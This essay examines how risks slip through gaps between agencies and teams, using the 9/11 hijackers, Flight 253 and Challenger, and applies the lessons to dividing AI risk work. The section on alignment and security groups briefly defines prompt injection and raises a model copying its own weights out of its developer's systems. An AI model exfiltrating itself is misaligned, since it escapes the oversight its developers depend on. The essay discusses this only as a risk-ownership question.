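# Organizational failures at agency and team boundaries: lessons for dividing AI risk work

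## How divided work leaves risks uncovered

A boundary failure occurs when each group does roughly its own part and harm comes through the gap between them. Investigators have described such failures in intelligence work, spaceflight, and aircraft design and building, and some artificial intelligence incidents since 2025 have been similar. In a simple invented example, a company asks one team to protect its warehouse against theft and another to protect it against fire. The theft team fits exit doors with electric locks that stay locked when the power fails, because burglars cut cables. The fire team fits a panel that switches off the power when a detector picks up smoke, because live wiring feeds a fire. Each team tests its own equipment, and each test passes. One night a pallet catches fire, the panel switches off the power, the doors stay locked and the night shift cannot get out.

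The warehouse case was not a component failure, because every device worked. In a component failure, a part stops working, as when a detector has a flat battery or a lock jams. The usual remedy is a better part or a spare, but a spare detector in the warehouse would only have made the power cut more certain. The case would have been plain negligence if, say, the fire team had signed for a test it never ran. A rough way to tell these cases apart is to imagine every group doing its own job to its own standard and ask whether the harm would still happen. Real disasters seldom give a clean answer, since somebody has usually failed to do their job properly, which is why the definition includes the word "roughly".

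*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a method of hazard analysis, describes accidents in which parts met their requirements but together caused harm. A rental company in Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When a ferry carried the cars, the device disabled them, and tow trucks had to clear the decks. In another case, the Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown, which sensors in the legs would signal. Unfolding the legs also produced a false signal. This was expected, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the software engineers had chosen to start the program early to even out the load on the processor. The software therefore shut down the engines 40 metres above the planet.

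Teams can share information, unlike mechanical parts such as locks and landing legs. An account of an organizational failure therefore has to explain why people didn't talk to each other, or why the hazard remained after they did.

### Why organizations divide work

The warehouse company had good reason to hire separate teams for locks and fire, since few people master both trades. Leveson and Thomas write that people have handled complexity for centuries by splitting systems into parts. They say this works when the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do together, and affect one another only in ways that an analyst can study pair by pair. Weight meets these conditions, so an analyst can weigh the parts separately and add the results. Safety often doesn't meet them, because it depends on how the parts interact.

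Some divisions exist to limit who has certain information. An intelligence service that tells every employee the names of its sources will soon lose those sources. Other divisions are set by law. Before 2001, the FBI alone was responsible for gathering intelligence on terrorism inside the United States, while the CIA worked abroad. Many people would still want some separation between a foreign spy service and the country's own residents.

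Checkers also need some distance from the people they check. The European Union's code of practice for developers of the most capable AI models, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, calls for each company that signs it to put an executive in charge of monitoring how the company handles the gravest risks. That executive must not also run the research or product work that creates the risks. But distance makes oversight harder, as the political theorist Dennis Thompson points out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017). An overseer has to know an organization well, and much of that knowledge comes from friends on the inside, on whom the overseer then depends.

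Dividing work can even make an operation safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute air traffic control's good safety record to the way its designers divided the airspace into sectors and phases of flight that hardly interact. Aircraft pass from one controller to the next under tight rules, and are kept far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake before it matters. Unlike in the warehouse case, somebody designed the boundaries between the parts as carefully as the parts themselves.

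### Four terms and six mechanisms

A hand-off is the point where one group passes information, a task or a decision to another, as when one air traffic controller transfers responsibility for an aircraft to the next.

The owner of a risk is the named person or group answerable for it from first sign to resolution. One group can own the risk of theft and another the risk of fire, while neither owns the risk of trapping people inside a building. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, found in discussions with practitioners that problems may persist or recur where several teams share responsibility and nobody is accountable from end to end. This finding rests on practitioners' accounts rather than a count of incidents, but it matches what inquiries into much larger failures have found.

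A decision right is the recognised authority to take a given step, such as stopping a test or a launch. Owners do not always have this authority. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, writes that people who knew about a defect in an organization may have had no power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known about it, though often they should have. Escalation connects these two groups by passing a warning up or across to someone with the right to act on it.

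The ways in which a risk slips between groups fall under six mechanisms. The warehouse could have come to grief through any of them.

1. Information not passed on. The lock supplier's data sheet states that the doors stay shut without current, and the sheet never leaves the theft team's files.
2. Information shared but unowned. Both teams hear about the locks at a joint meeting and write it down, and neither has the job of doing anything about it.
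3. A warning put in the wrong category. A guard reports that the doors stuck during a power cut, and the facilities desk logs a nuisance repair instead of a danger to life.
4. An untested assumption about another group. The fire team takes it for granted that the exit locks open when the current stops, because they did in the last building.
5. Checking relaxed because others check. An inspector finds two valid certificates and skips the drill that would have tried both systems at once.
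6. Nobody with a clear decision right to stop. A shift manager sees the danger the day before opening, and nobody can tell her who may keep the building closed.

Divided work can leave risks uncovered without anyone acting in bad faith. Information can stay within one team or agency even when nobody hides it, a pattern the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The inspector with the two certificates resembles the bystanders in psychologists' experiments, who were each less inclined to help because others could.

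The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the September 2001 attacks for the US Congress, described two small episodes in its 2004 report that show how ordinary such gaps look to the people inside the agencies. In December 1998 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, declared in a memorandum that the country was at war with terrorists and that he wanted no resources spared. The director of the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, believed that the memorandum applied only to the CIA. CIA officials thought it was meant for everyone else, since they were already doing all they could. A phone call would have tested either assumption. In August 2001 the president's daily intelligence briefing reported that the FBI had 70 full investigations under way related to al Qaeda, which the president found heartening. The CIA had simply repeated the FBI's own statement, and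 the commission found that no one had looked into what lay behind it.

The mechanisms need different fixes, so it matters which one is at work. More reports would help with the data sheet in the files but not with the meeting where everybody took notes. The 9/11 Commission made a similar point. It argued that poor information sharing was a symptom of a deeper problem, which was that no one was firmly in charge of managing each case. One event can involve several mechanisms, so sorting cases by mechanism takes some judgement.

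### The problem of many hands

When a failure occurs at a boundary between agencies or teams, it is also hard to say afterwards who should answer for it. Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute in many ways to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever was at the top or everyone together. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

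In his later work, Thompson rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same, because if it clears one official, it clears the next, until nobody is responsible. He also advises describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused the damage from an oil spill, but particular people did fail to take the usual precautions at the well. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, go further and call it "too quick" to conclude that responsibility can go missing in principle. Thompson concedes that individual responsibility leaves some of the harm unaccounted for, since the total can exceed what the individual mistakes add up to.

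Who is blamed after a failure affects how well risks are covered beforehand, because people who expect never to be held responsible for a gap have little reason to look for it.

Lawyers now face the same problem with AI products, where one company builds the model, another fits it into a service and a third may add processing of its own. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may come from how these companies' technologies interact and may not appear until a customer uses the result. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar weakness in the European Union's AI Act. The Act assumes that companies further down the supply chain can manage risks by relying on assurances from those above them. Firms that supply tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, often fall outside the Act's main categories.

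### Alignment, security and policy groups

Three kinds of groups do much of the work on risks from advanced AI. Alignment groups work on what a model tries to do. Their usual problem is a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend, with no attacker involved, and they study how to train models, interpret the computation inside them and detect when they deceive. Security groups protect systems from intrusion and misuse, including theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. Policy groups work on the rules and institutions that govern AI, such as what a developer must report, who may inspect a model and who could order a company to hold one back.

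*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the technical groups by intent. Safety, which in the paper includes alignment, concerns unintended harm, and security concerns deliberate attack. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message. If she is worried about noise on the line, she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, and Bob recomputes it to see whether it matches. An attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to protect against tampering. A specialist who protects the message perfectly against noise can therefore still leave it open to tampering.

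Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the two fields overlap. A model that trusts its inputs too readily has an alignment flaw that makes prompt injection easier, and a patch for one weakness may create another. They also note that usage of the terms varies, and that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety issue.

Some risks do not clearly belong to one team, such as a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems. Lin and colleagues say that security requires an intentional adversary, such as a hacker, criminal organization, state or malicious insider, and they place a powerful system that pursues misaligned aims under safety. The glossary of the European code of practice, however, lists AI models among insider threats. The event is therefore an alignment problem by the first definition and a security problem by the second. Either definition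 would work if both teams used it, but if the alignment team uses the second and the security team uses the first, each will think the event belongs to the other.

These groups are spread across many organizations. Large laboratories such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people of all three kinds, generally in separate teams. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour, as do government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. University researchers work on all of these subjects, and campaign groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI press legislators to act.

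No single person or body oversees all the groups working on AI risk. A laboratory's teams answer to its executives and board, an institute to its government, and a campaign group to its donors, while professors largely choose their own problems. Lines of authority can be unclear even within one organization. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the American center, nominally an independent division of its department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the center's independence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. These auditors may catch many problems, but an auditor hired by one company has no evident authority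 over a fault that begins in that company's model and appears in another's product.

Before September 2001, the director of central intelligence was responsible for directing all the American intelligence agencies, but he did not control the budgets of agencies outside the CIA and had little insight into how they spent their money.

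## The CIA, the FBI and two hijackers, 2000 to 2001, and the airliner bomb plot of 2009

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were two of the five men who hijacked American Airlines Flight 77 and flew it into the Pentagon on 11 September 2001. By then the CIA had known for twenty months that Mihdhar held a visa for the United States, and for eighteen months that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. The FBI learned both facts only on 22 August 2001.

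Investigators later reconstructed these events largely from computer records of who had opened which message, because the people involved remembered little. Much of the detail comes from *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG had no authority over the CIA, and it found a crucial unsent report to the FBI only in February 2004, when its investigators noticed the title in a list of files. The official accounts use pseudonyms for most of the officers, such as Dwight and Jane.

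### The meeting in Kuala Lumpur

In late 1999, National Security Agency (NSA) analysts were studying communications linked to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East with ties to al Qaeda's 1998 bombings of the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. They learned that men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem were planning to meet in Malaysia in early January, and reported this to the CIA and the FBI. The NSA's own database contained enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al-Hazmi, but its analysts did not look because they saw their job as answering other agencies' requests, and no agency had asked.

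*Three 9/11 Hijackers*, a 9/11 Commission staff statement, found that with Hazmi's surname, the CIA could have asked the State Department to check its visa records. The records would have shown that Hazmi, like Mihdhar, had a US visa, and that the same post in Jeddah had issued both on almost the same day. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told the staff that he would not have expected the NSA to do this work and was unsure whether he could order it to.

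The officers tracking Khalid had more success. They identified him as Khalid al-Mihdhar, got a photocopy of his Saudi passport and found that he had a visa allowing multiple entries to the United States until April 2000. His visa application gave New York as his destination. From 5 to 8 January, watchers in Kuala Lumpur followed and photographed him as he met several other men. They included Hazmi and an al Qaeda operative nicknamed Khallad, who later helped direct the October 2000 bombing of the destroyer USS Cole, which killed 17 American sailors. The watchers did not know who either man was at the time.

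### The report that stayed in draft

The CIA's Bin Ladin unit had 40 to 50 staff, four of them on assignment from the FBI. One of the four, an agent whom the Justice Department OIG calls Dwight, opened the cables about Mihdhar's visa within hours of their arrival. On the morning of 5 January 2000, he began writing a formal report to FBI headquarters and the FBI's New York office. It included the passport and visa details, the possible links to the embassy bombings and the planned stay in New York. Only a supervisor could release the report. That afternoon a CIA desk officer added a note asking colleagues to "hold off" for now, on the instructions of the unit's deputy chief. About a week later Dwight e-mailed the deputy chief to ask whether the report was "a no go" or needed rewriting. Investigators found no reply. In February he had a contractor delete several of his other drafts but save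 this one.

About three hours after adding the note, the same desk officer cabled several CIA stations that Mihdhar's travel documents had gone to the FBI. Neither agency has a record of the transfer, and she could not remember who had told her about it. Anyone who relied on her cable would have thought the FBI already had the documents. Mary, an FBI analyst in the unit, read it but had not opened the earlier cables about the visa.

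The deputy chief, the desk officer and Dwight all said that they did not remember the report, and the Justice Department's investigators could not establish why it stalled. The CIA OIG's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) says the draft was apparently in the wrong format or needed editing. The Bin Ladin unit released more than 1,000 such reports between July 1999 and September 2001, most of them to the FBI. This is evidence against a general policy of withholding information from the FBI, though it does not explain why this report stalled. Nobody had the task of checking whether a report held "for now" was ever released.

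On 5 and 6 January, a CIA officer assigned to FBI headquarters did brief two supervisors there on Mihdhar's movements. He then e-mailed his CIA colleagues a record of exactly what he had said, in case the FBI later complained that he had left something out. The e-mail does not mention the visa, although he had opened cables about it. Hill (2002) told Congress in *The Intelligence Community's Knowledge of the September 11 Hijackers* that the officer promised to bring the FBI in as soon as anything pointed to a crime or to a known FBI case, and that the second supervisor thought this was a fine approach. Under that test, the CIA did not yet have to involve the FBI when a suspected al Qaeda member had permission to enter the United States.

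All four FBI employees in the Bin Ladin unit had opened at least one message that mentioned the visa, but none of them made sure that the FBI knew about it. The Justice Department OIG found that the two agencies had never agreed on what the four were supposed to do. Some CIA staff assumed that the four would pick out whatever the FBI needed, and one said that the CIA was not going to "spoon feed" the bureau. The four did not think that selecting information for the FBI was their job. They feared that CIA colleagues would treat them as moles, they could not read everything, and they needed permission to pass anything on, even by telephone. No written agreement set out their duties. Where the FBI appraised their work at all, it used the criteria for their old jobs.

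The same misunderstanding occurred in reverse in New York. FBI agents there believed that a CIA officer in their building would alert them to anything relevant. He thought he only had to print the material and leave it in a secure room where agents could read it. People on both sides assumed that having a colleague from the other agency there meant information was being shared, and a short conversation about duties would have corrected this.

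### Bangkok, Los Angeles and the sixty readers

On 8 January Mihdhar, Hazmi and Khallad flew from Kuala Lumpur to Bangkok. CIA headquarters sent an urgent message the next day, but the three had already disappeared into the city. Officials in Bangkok reported the loss on 13 January. The next day the head of the al Qaeda unit told his superiors that officers were still tracking the men, though the 9/11 Commission found no evidence that anyone was. Thai authorities agreed to watch for them if they left the country. Nobody warned the American immigration service, although a man with a US visa could obviously be heading for the United States. Mihdhar and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January.

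In early March the CIA's Bangkok station reported that Hazmi had taken that flight. Hill found that the cable was marked "Action Required: None, FYI". The next day another station replied that it had read "with interest" that a member of the group had gone to the United States. Neither message led to any action. The officer who had been following the men had moved on to other work, and none of the FBI's people in the unit opened the March cable. The sender had marked a warning as information only, and headquarters staff told Hill's team that they often had no time even to read such cables.

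The CIA OIG counted 50 to 60 people who read at least one of six cables about the pair's travel between January and March 2000. They included managers and junior employees, analysts and operations officers, and staff on loan from the NSA and the FBI. The count is a little less damning than it sounds, because some people saw only one cable and several FBI staff said they often skimmed. Each reader could see from the distribution list that many others had the same message. Their inaction fits what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, though nobody has shown that this was the cause.

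Any of several CIA offices could have put the two names on TIPOFF, the State Department's terrorist watchlist, which consular and border officers used to decide whom to admit. CIA headquarters had reminded its offices of this duty in December 1999. Yet an employee who knew about the Malaysia meeting told Hill's team that it was "not incumbent" on the Bin Ladin unit to list such people. Others said they had never been formally trained to do it. The CIA's inspector general concluded that the agency had no coherent, functioning watchlisting programme. The reasons were overwork, confusion over who was responsible, and poor management.

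In San Diego, the two men made little effort to hide. They rented an apartment, bought a car and took flying lessons under their own names, and the local telephone directory listed Hazmi. In May 2000 they moved into the house of an FBI informant. The local FBI office had no reason to ask about them because nobody had told it that they mattered. Mihdhar left for Yemen in June, while Hazmi stayed in the United States.

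### The photographs in New York

The Cole investigation revived the case in January 2001. A source who worked for both the CIA and the FBI looked at a photograph from Kuala Lumpur and recognised Khallad, by then a leading suspect in the bombing. This meant that Mihdhar had met a man who had killed Americans. An FBI agent attended most of the interview, but the source spoke almost no English, and the CIA officer, who was the agent's friend, usually did not stop to translate. The CIA recorded the identification in an internal report that the FBI could not see. The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* treats the episode as evidence that information can fail to pass even between people who like and trust each other.

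In May 2001, as reports of an impending attack multiplied, a CIA official assigned to the FBI, whom the commission calls John, began to wonder about the old Malaysia meeting. He read that Mihdhar had a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but he was thinking about Southeast Asia and did not ask whether the men were in the United States. John said the CIA played "zone defense", like a sports team in which each player guards an area, while FBI agents played "man-to-man" and followed a suspect wherever he went. Mihdhar had left one CIA zone for another country, and the FBI had not yet begun to follow him.

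John gave three of the photographs to Jane, an FBI analyst at headquarters, and she took them to a meeting in New York on 11 June with FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing. The agents asked why the people in the pictures had been followed and photographed, and where the rest of the pictures were. Jane had found some NSA reports on the planning of the Malaysia meeting. The reports linked Mihdhar to a facility the agents knew well from the embassy bombings case, but she kept them back because they carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission.

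Dave, a CIA analyst, was also in the room. He knew about Mihdhar's visa and plan to visit New York, Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, and the link to Khallad. Nobody asked him directly, and he didn't volunteer any of this. He later said he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. The agents left without the facts that might have started a search, and two days later Mihdhar received a new US visa. He flew to New York on 4 July.

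The hand-off failed even though everyone was in the same meeting. Better computer links or more joint meetings would not have helped much, because Dave thought he could not speak and Jane did not know he was holding back. One person with the authority to decide on the spot what the agents could hear could have solved the problem.

### The wall

Jane's caution came from "the wall", the name people in the FBI and the Justice Department gave to the barriers between intelligence work and criminal cases. The worry behind it was genuine, because the FBI had spied unlawfully on political figures and dissidents under its director J. Edgar Hoover. After investigations in the 1970s, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. It created a special court that could approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States without the evidence of a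 crime that an ordinary warrant requires. Courts took the law to mean that foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of the surveillance. Without that limit, prosecutors could have used the easier warrants to build ordinary criminal cases, and a judge might then have thrown out the evidence.

The prosecution of Aldrich Ames for espionage in 1994 intensified the worry. Richard Scruggs, who ran the Justice Department office that took FISA applications to the court, thought FBI agents had consulted prosecutors so often during the investigation that a judge might find the warrants improper. Ames pleaded guilty, so no court ruled on the question. According to *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), Scruggs then made the first known proposal to separate intelligence agents from criminal agents as well as from prosecutors.

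The department argued over the rules for more than a year before Attorney General Janet Reno issued them in July 1995. They required the FBI to share relevant intelligence with the department's criminal prosecutors, but through a process that stopped prosecutors from directing or controlling the intelligence work. The drafters had considered making Scruggs's office the gatekeeper for these contacts and decided against it. The rules covered dealings between agents and prosecutors, and did not restrict what one FBI agent could tell another.

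People almost immediately behaved as though the rules were much stricter than they were. Scruggs's office acted as gatekeeper anyway, and threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to the court if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that sharing too much could be a "career stopper". Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could not share anything from FISA surveillance with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that they could not share any intelligence with them at all. The NSA then put its own restrictions on reports about Bin Ladin. According to the 9/11 Commission, separate reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 all found that staff were routinely ignoring the intent of the 1995 procedures.

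Agents could lose a case or a career by sharing too much, but faced no identifiable penalty for sharing too little. The wall is a good example of Vaughan's structural secrecy, but it explains only part of the failure to share information. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported Grewe's finding that the 1995 procedures did not apply to information from the CIA and the NSA. The CIA could have told the FBI about Mihdhar's visa in January 2000 without breaching the wall.

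### The search of August 2001

In the summer of 2001 John asked Mary, the FBI analyst in the Bin Ladin unit, to look through the Malaysia material again in her free time. She started on 24 July and found the cable about Mihdhar's visa that day. On 21 August she found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi's flight and saw at once what it meant. The next day she and Jane learned from the immigration service that Mihdhar had entered the country on 4 July. On 24 August, at Mary's request, the CIA had both men put on the watchlist. Without new intelligence, the two analysts did in a few days what dozens of readers had not done in eighteen months, because they had a question to answer and divided the work between them.

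The wall then hindered the case again. Jane telephoned the New York office on 23 August and, unusually for her, stressed that the matter was urgent. But she marked the written request she sent on 28 August "routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. An agent on the Cole investigation saw it and wanted to join the search, which would have brought in more agents and faster legal tools. Jane told him that only intelligence agents could take part and asked him to delete his copy. She then passed on an FBI lawyer's advice that a criminal agent could not even attend an interview if the FBI found Mihdhar. The agent replied that "someday someone will die".

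The 9/11 Commission later concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules. Agents could have searched for Mihdhar under the existing Cole case, and the NSA had already agreed to let the criminal investigators use its information. The misunderstanding kept the people who knew most about al Qaeda out of the search.

The office instead gave the search to one agent who had never handled an intelligence investigation, and another urgent matter occupied him until 4 September. He checked criminal and driving records and called Marriott hotels, since Mihdhar had given a Marriott in New York as his address. He filled in an immigration alert but did not tick the box for terrorism. A search of a commercial database turned up nothing, though the FBI found records on Hazmi there after the attacks. On 10 September he drafted a request to the Los Angeles office, and it went out the next day.

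### Whose case was it?

The commission put this question to senior CIA officials. James Pavitt, who ran the agency's clandestine operations, said that everyone involved was responsible for making the case work, that headquarters existed to support the officers in the field, and that the Counterterrorist Center was supposed to manage all the parts of the operation. Cofer Black, who ran the center, remembered the operation as "interesting, but not heavy water yet". The head of the al Qaeda unit did not think it was his job to direct what others should do. The commission's staff thought both men were among the best the CIA had, and took their answers as evidence about the system more than about them.

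The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs with no attending physician looking after the patient. The staff statement makes a similar point about blame, that if everyone who could have made the missing watchlist entry is responsible for its absence, then in effect no one is.

An owner with too narrow a task can leave a similar gap. The CIA had given responsibility for Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, to a branch that hunted fugitives. That made sense while the main aim was to arrest him. But in 2000 and 2001 reports arrived that he was a senior al Qaeda figure and was sending people to the United States, and no unit had the job of working out what they meant. On 28 August 2001 the Bin Ladin unit learned that his nickname was Mukhtar. Other reports that year had described a Mukhtar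 who seemed to be planning attacks, but nobody connected those reports to him.

The CIA OIG also faulted individuals. It argued that a systemic failure should not excuse the officials responsible for the system, and it recommended that an outside board review several senior managers. Its investigators found no misconduct or lawbreaking, but they did find people who had not done their work to a reasonable standard, so the case fits the definition of a boundary failure only roughly. Still, most of those people would have needed to do only slightly more than their own jobs, and it is hard to name one person whose job clearly covered the whole task.

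### What hindsight adds

The commission doubted that putting the two men on a watchlist would, on its own, have prevented the attacks. Al Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country, and neither Mihdhar nor Hazmi was a pilot. The aviation regulator kept a separate no-fly list, so a TIPOFF entry would not have kept them off a domestic flight. The staff thought that watching the men was more promising. In December 2000 Hazmi joined Hani Hanjour, who probably piloted Flight 77, and the two later met hijackers from another team. But the FBI would have had to watch patiently for months, which it might not have been capable of doing, and its agents could have lost the men.

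The CIA's inspector general was more optimistic, and thought an earlier listing could have stopped Mihdhar from returning in July 2001. The commission believed that detaining the pair in late August might have derailed the plot, but that finding them in time would have needed luck as well as skill. There is strong evidence that the agencies missed a chance to disrupt the plot, but little that any single step would have saved the victims.

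A deeper objection comes from Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 book *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision*, which examined why the United States did not foresee the Japanese attack of 1941. She used "signals" for the clues that pointed to the real danger and "noise" for the mass of irrelevant or misleading information around them. She argued that American officials had plenty of signals but could not pick them out in advance. The commission quotes her remark that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but beforehand it is obscure and has conflicting meanings.

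Officials had many other threats to assess in 2001. On 24 May alone, they were dealing with alleged plots in Yemen and Italy and a possible cell in Canada. Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one speculative theory among many, since warnings numbered in the tens of thousands or more. Most reports pointed to threats abroad, and the CIA's interest in the Malaysia meeting had also been focused abroad. By late August, a section at FBI headquarters knew about the search for Mihdhar, an Arizona agent's memo about suspicious students at flight schools, and the arrest in Minnesota of Zacarias Moussaoui, an extremist who wanted to learn to fly a Boeing 747. Hill reported that nobody there saw what the three might mean together. The number of warnings and their focus abroad make this failure more understandable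 than it looks now.

The commission's staff replied that hindsight did not distort their criticism of the earliest steps. At the turn of 2000 al Qaeda was the government's top national security concern, and the communications that led to Mihdhar came from some of the best sources on the group. Wohlstetter's argument explains well why a reader of the March 2000 cable could not be expected to foresee the attack on the Pentagon, but it does little to excuse the unsent report. Dwight had already picked out the signal and written it down, and needed only a yes or no. The agents in New York had also asked the right questions and were waiting for answers.

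### The reforms of 2004

Heavy information sharing between agencies did not guarantee that the important item would get through, although the usual lesson from this history is that they should share more. From December 1999 to early January 2000, fear of attacks at the millennium led agencies to share information they normally kept to themselves, and the commission credited this with much of the government's success in those weeks. Dwight's report stalled in the same period, and the same investigative reports describe staff who felt swamped by the traffic.

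The USA PATRIOT Act removed part of the wall in October 2001. It changed FISA so that foreign intelligence had to be only a "significant purpose" of surveillance, as Grewe notes, and this made it much safer for intelligence agents to work with prosecutors. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence, who would lead all the agencies but, unlike the earlier director of central intelligence, would not also run the CIA. It also required the president to build a system for sharing terrorism information across the government. Wider access to secrets does, however, give more people the chance to leak them.

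The same law gave a statutory basis to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), which President George W. Bush had set up by executive order that August. Analysts from different agencies worked there together, with access to many of their home agencies' databases. The center became the government's main body for analysing terrorism intelligence, except in purely domestic cases, and it kept the central database of suspected terrorists from which officials drew up watchlists. It could assign roles to agencies in its plans, but the law forbade it to direct operations.

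### Flight 253

On 25 December 2009 Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a 23-year-old Nigerian, tried to set off a bomb hidden in his underwear as Northwest Airlines Flight 253 from Amsterdam approached Detroit with nearly 300 people on board. The device burned but did not explode properly, and passengers and crew overpowered him. Al Qaeda's branch in Yemen had supplied the bomb.

Five weeks earlier, on 18 November, Abdulmutallab's father told officials at the American embassy in Nigeria that he feared his son had fallen under the influence of extremists and was going to Yemen. Unlike the CIA officers of January 2000, the embassy staff reported this promptly to other agencies. The NCTC entered the name in its database but did not put Abdulmutallab on a watchlist, because the father's warning alone did not meet the standard for listing. State Department staff misspelled the name when they searched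 for a visa and at first thought he did not have one, though he had held a US visa since 2008. Intelligence agencies also had fragments of information suggesting that the Yemeni branch wanted to strike the United States, and some that partly identified Abdulmutallab.

The White House published a summary of its review on 7 January 2010. The reviewers concluded that the government had enough information to have potentially disrupted the plot, and that analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC could have seen all of it. They attributed the failure much more to not connecting the information than to not sharing it. John Brennan, the president's counterterrorism adviser, told reporters that no agency, team or task force had been responsible for the follow-up investigation. In 2000 the vital facts had largely stayed in the CIA, whereas in 2009 they were available to analysts whose job was to combine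 them, but nobody had the task of pursuing the lead to its end.

The review also described a deliberate overlap in the reformed system. The CIA and the NCTC both analysed terrorism intelligence from every source, so that one might catch what the other missed, but both missed the 2009 plot. The review does not show that analysts in one place relaxed because they trusted the other. More likely, both groups were short of time and looking elsewhere. The duplicate coverage gave less protection than its designers expected because the two groups had similar information and similar priorities.

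In May 2010 the Senate Intelligence Committee listed 14 points of failure and was less willing to say that information sharing had worked. The CIA had not distributed a key report until after the attempted bombing, and FBI analysts could not access all the relevant material. Other failures involved work that people could have done with the information they had. The NCTC's watchlisting office did not look for further evidence against Abdulmutallab, and analysts focused on the threat to Americans in Yemen rather than the threat to the United States itself. The commission had described a similar gap before the 2001 attacks, when US foreign intelligence agencies watched for attacks abroad, domestic agencies waited for signs of a plot at home, and nobody looked for foreigners coming to attack targets in the United States. The Senate committee concluded that no agency saw itself as responsible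 for tracking and identifying all terrorist threats, although Congress had given the NCTC a mandate close to that.

Wohlstetter's objection applies here too. The White House reviewers described the clues as fragments scattered through a large volume of other data, and a father's worry that his son has turned to extremism is seldom followed by a bombing attempt. One near-disaster also does not show that the reforms failed. Three months earlier, the FBI had stopped Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway after the NSA passed it an intercepted e-mail, the kind of hand-off that had gone wrong with Mihdhar. Flight 253 supports the narrower conclusion that wider access to information does not by itself make someone responsible for each warning.

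To address that gap, President Barack Obama ordered the intelligence agencies to assign specific responsibility for investigating every lead on a high-priority threat, and the NCTC set up a Pursuit Group whose analysts were to follow up fragments of intelligence that did not yet belong to anyone's case.

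## Challenger and Columbia: warnings that did not reach the people deciding

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986 because a joint in one of its two booster rockets leaked burning gas. All seven people on board died. Unlike the clues about the September 2001 hijackers, which were scattered among agencies with nobody assigned to follow them up, the joint problem had a responsible manager, a file number and a regular place in meetings. Engineers had been writing memos about it since 1977, but the officials who approved the launch did not know how worried some of those engineers were.

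The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the joint's history from memos, review charts and sworn testimony, and blamed a flawed decision process. Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996) that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct, and traces it to years in which NASA's staff came to see damage to the joint as normal. The two explanations call for different fixes. NASA mostly acted on the commission's explanation, and in 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia.

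### The booster joint

Each booster's motor consisted of four steel cylinders full of solid fuel, stacked end to end. Workers assembled the stack at the launch site, so engineers called the joints between the cylinders field joints. The bottom rim of each cylinder formed a tongue that slid into a slot in the top rim of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, each about as thick as a pencil, ran around the joint to stop burning gas from escaping. Putty on the inner side shielded them from the heat.

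At ignition, the gas pressure was supposed to push the inner, or primary, ring into the gap between the metal surfaces and seal it, with the secondary ring as a backup. Thiokol, the Utah company that designed and built the boosters, had calculated that the pressure would also squeeze the gap shut. In 1977 its engineers tested a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the gap opened instead, by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 mm). The rings therefore had to spring outwards and follow the metal within a fraction of a second. If the primary ring was slow, the gap might already be too wide for the secondary ring to seal.

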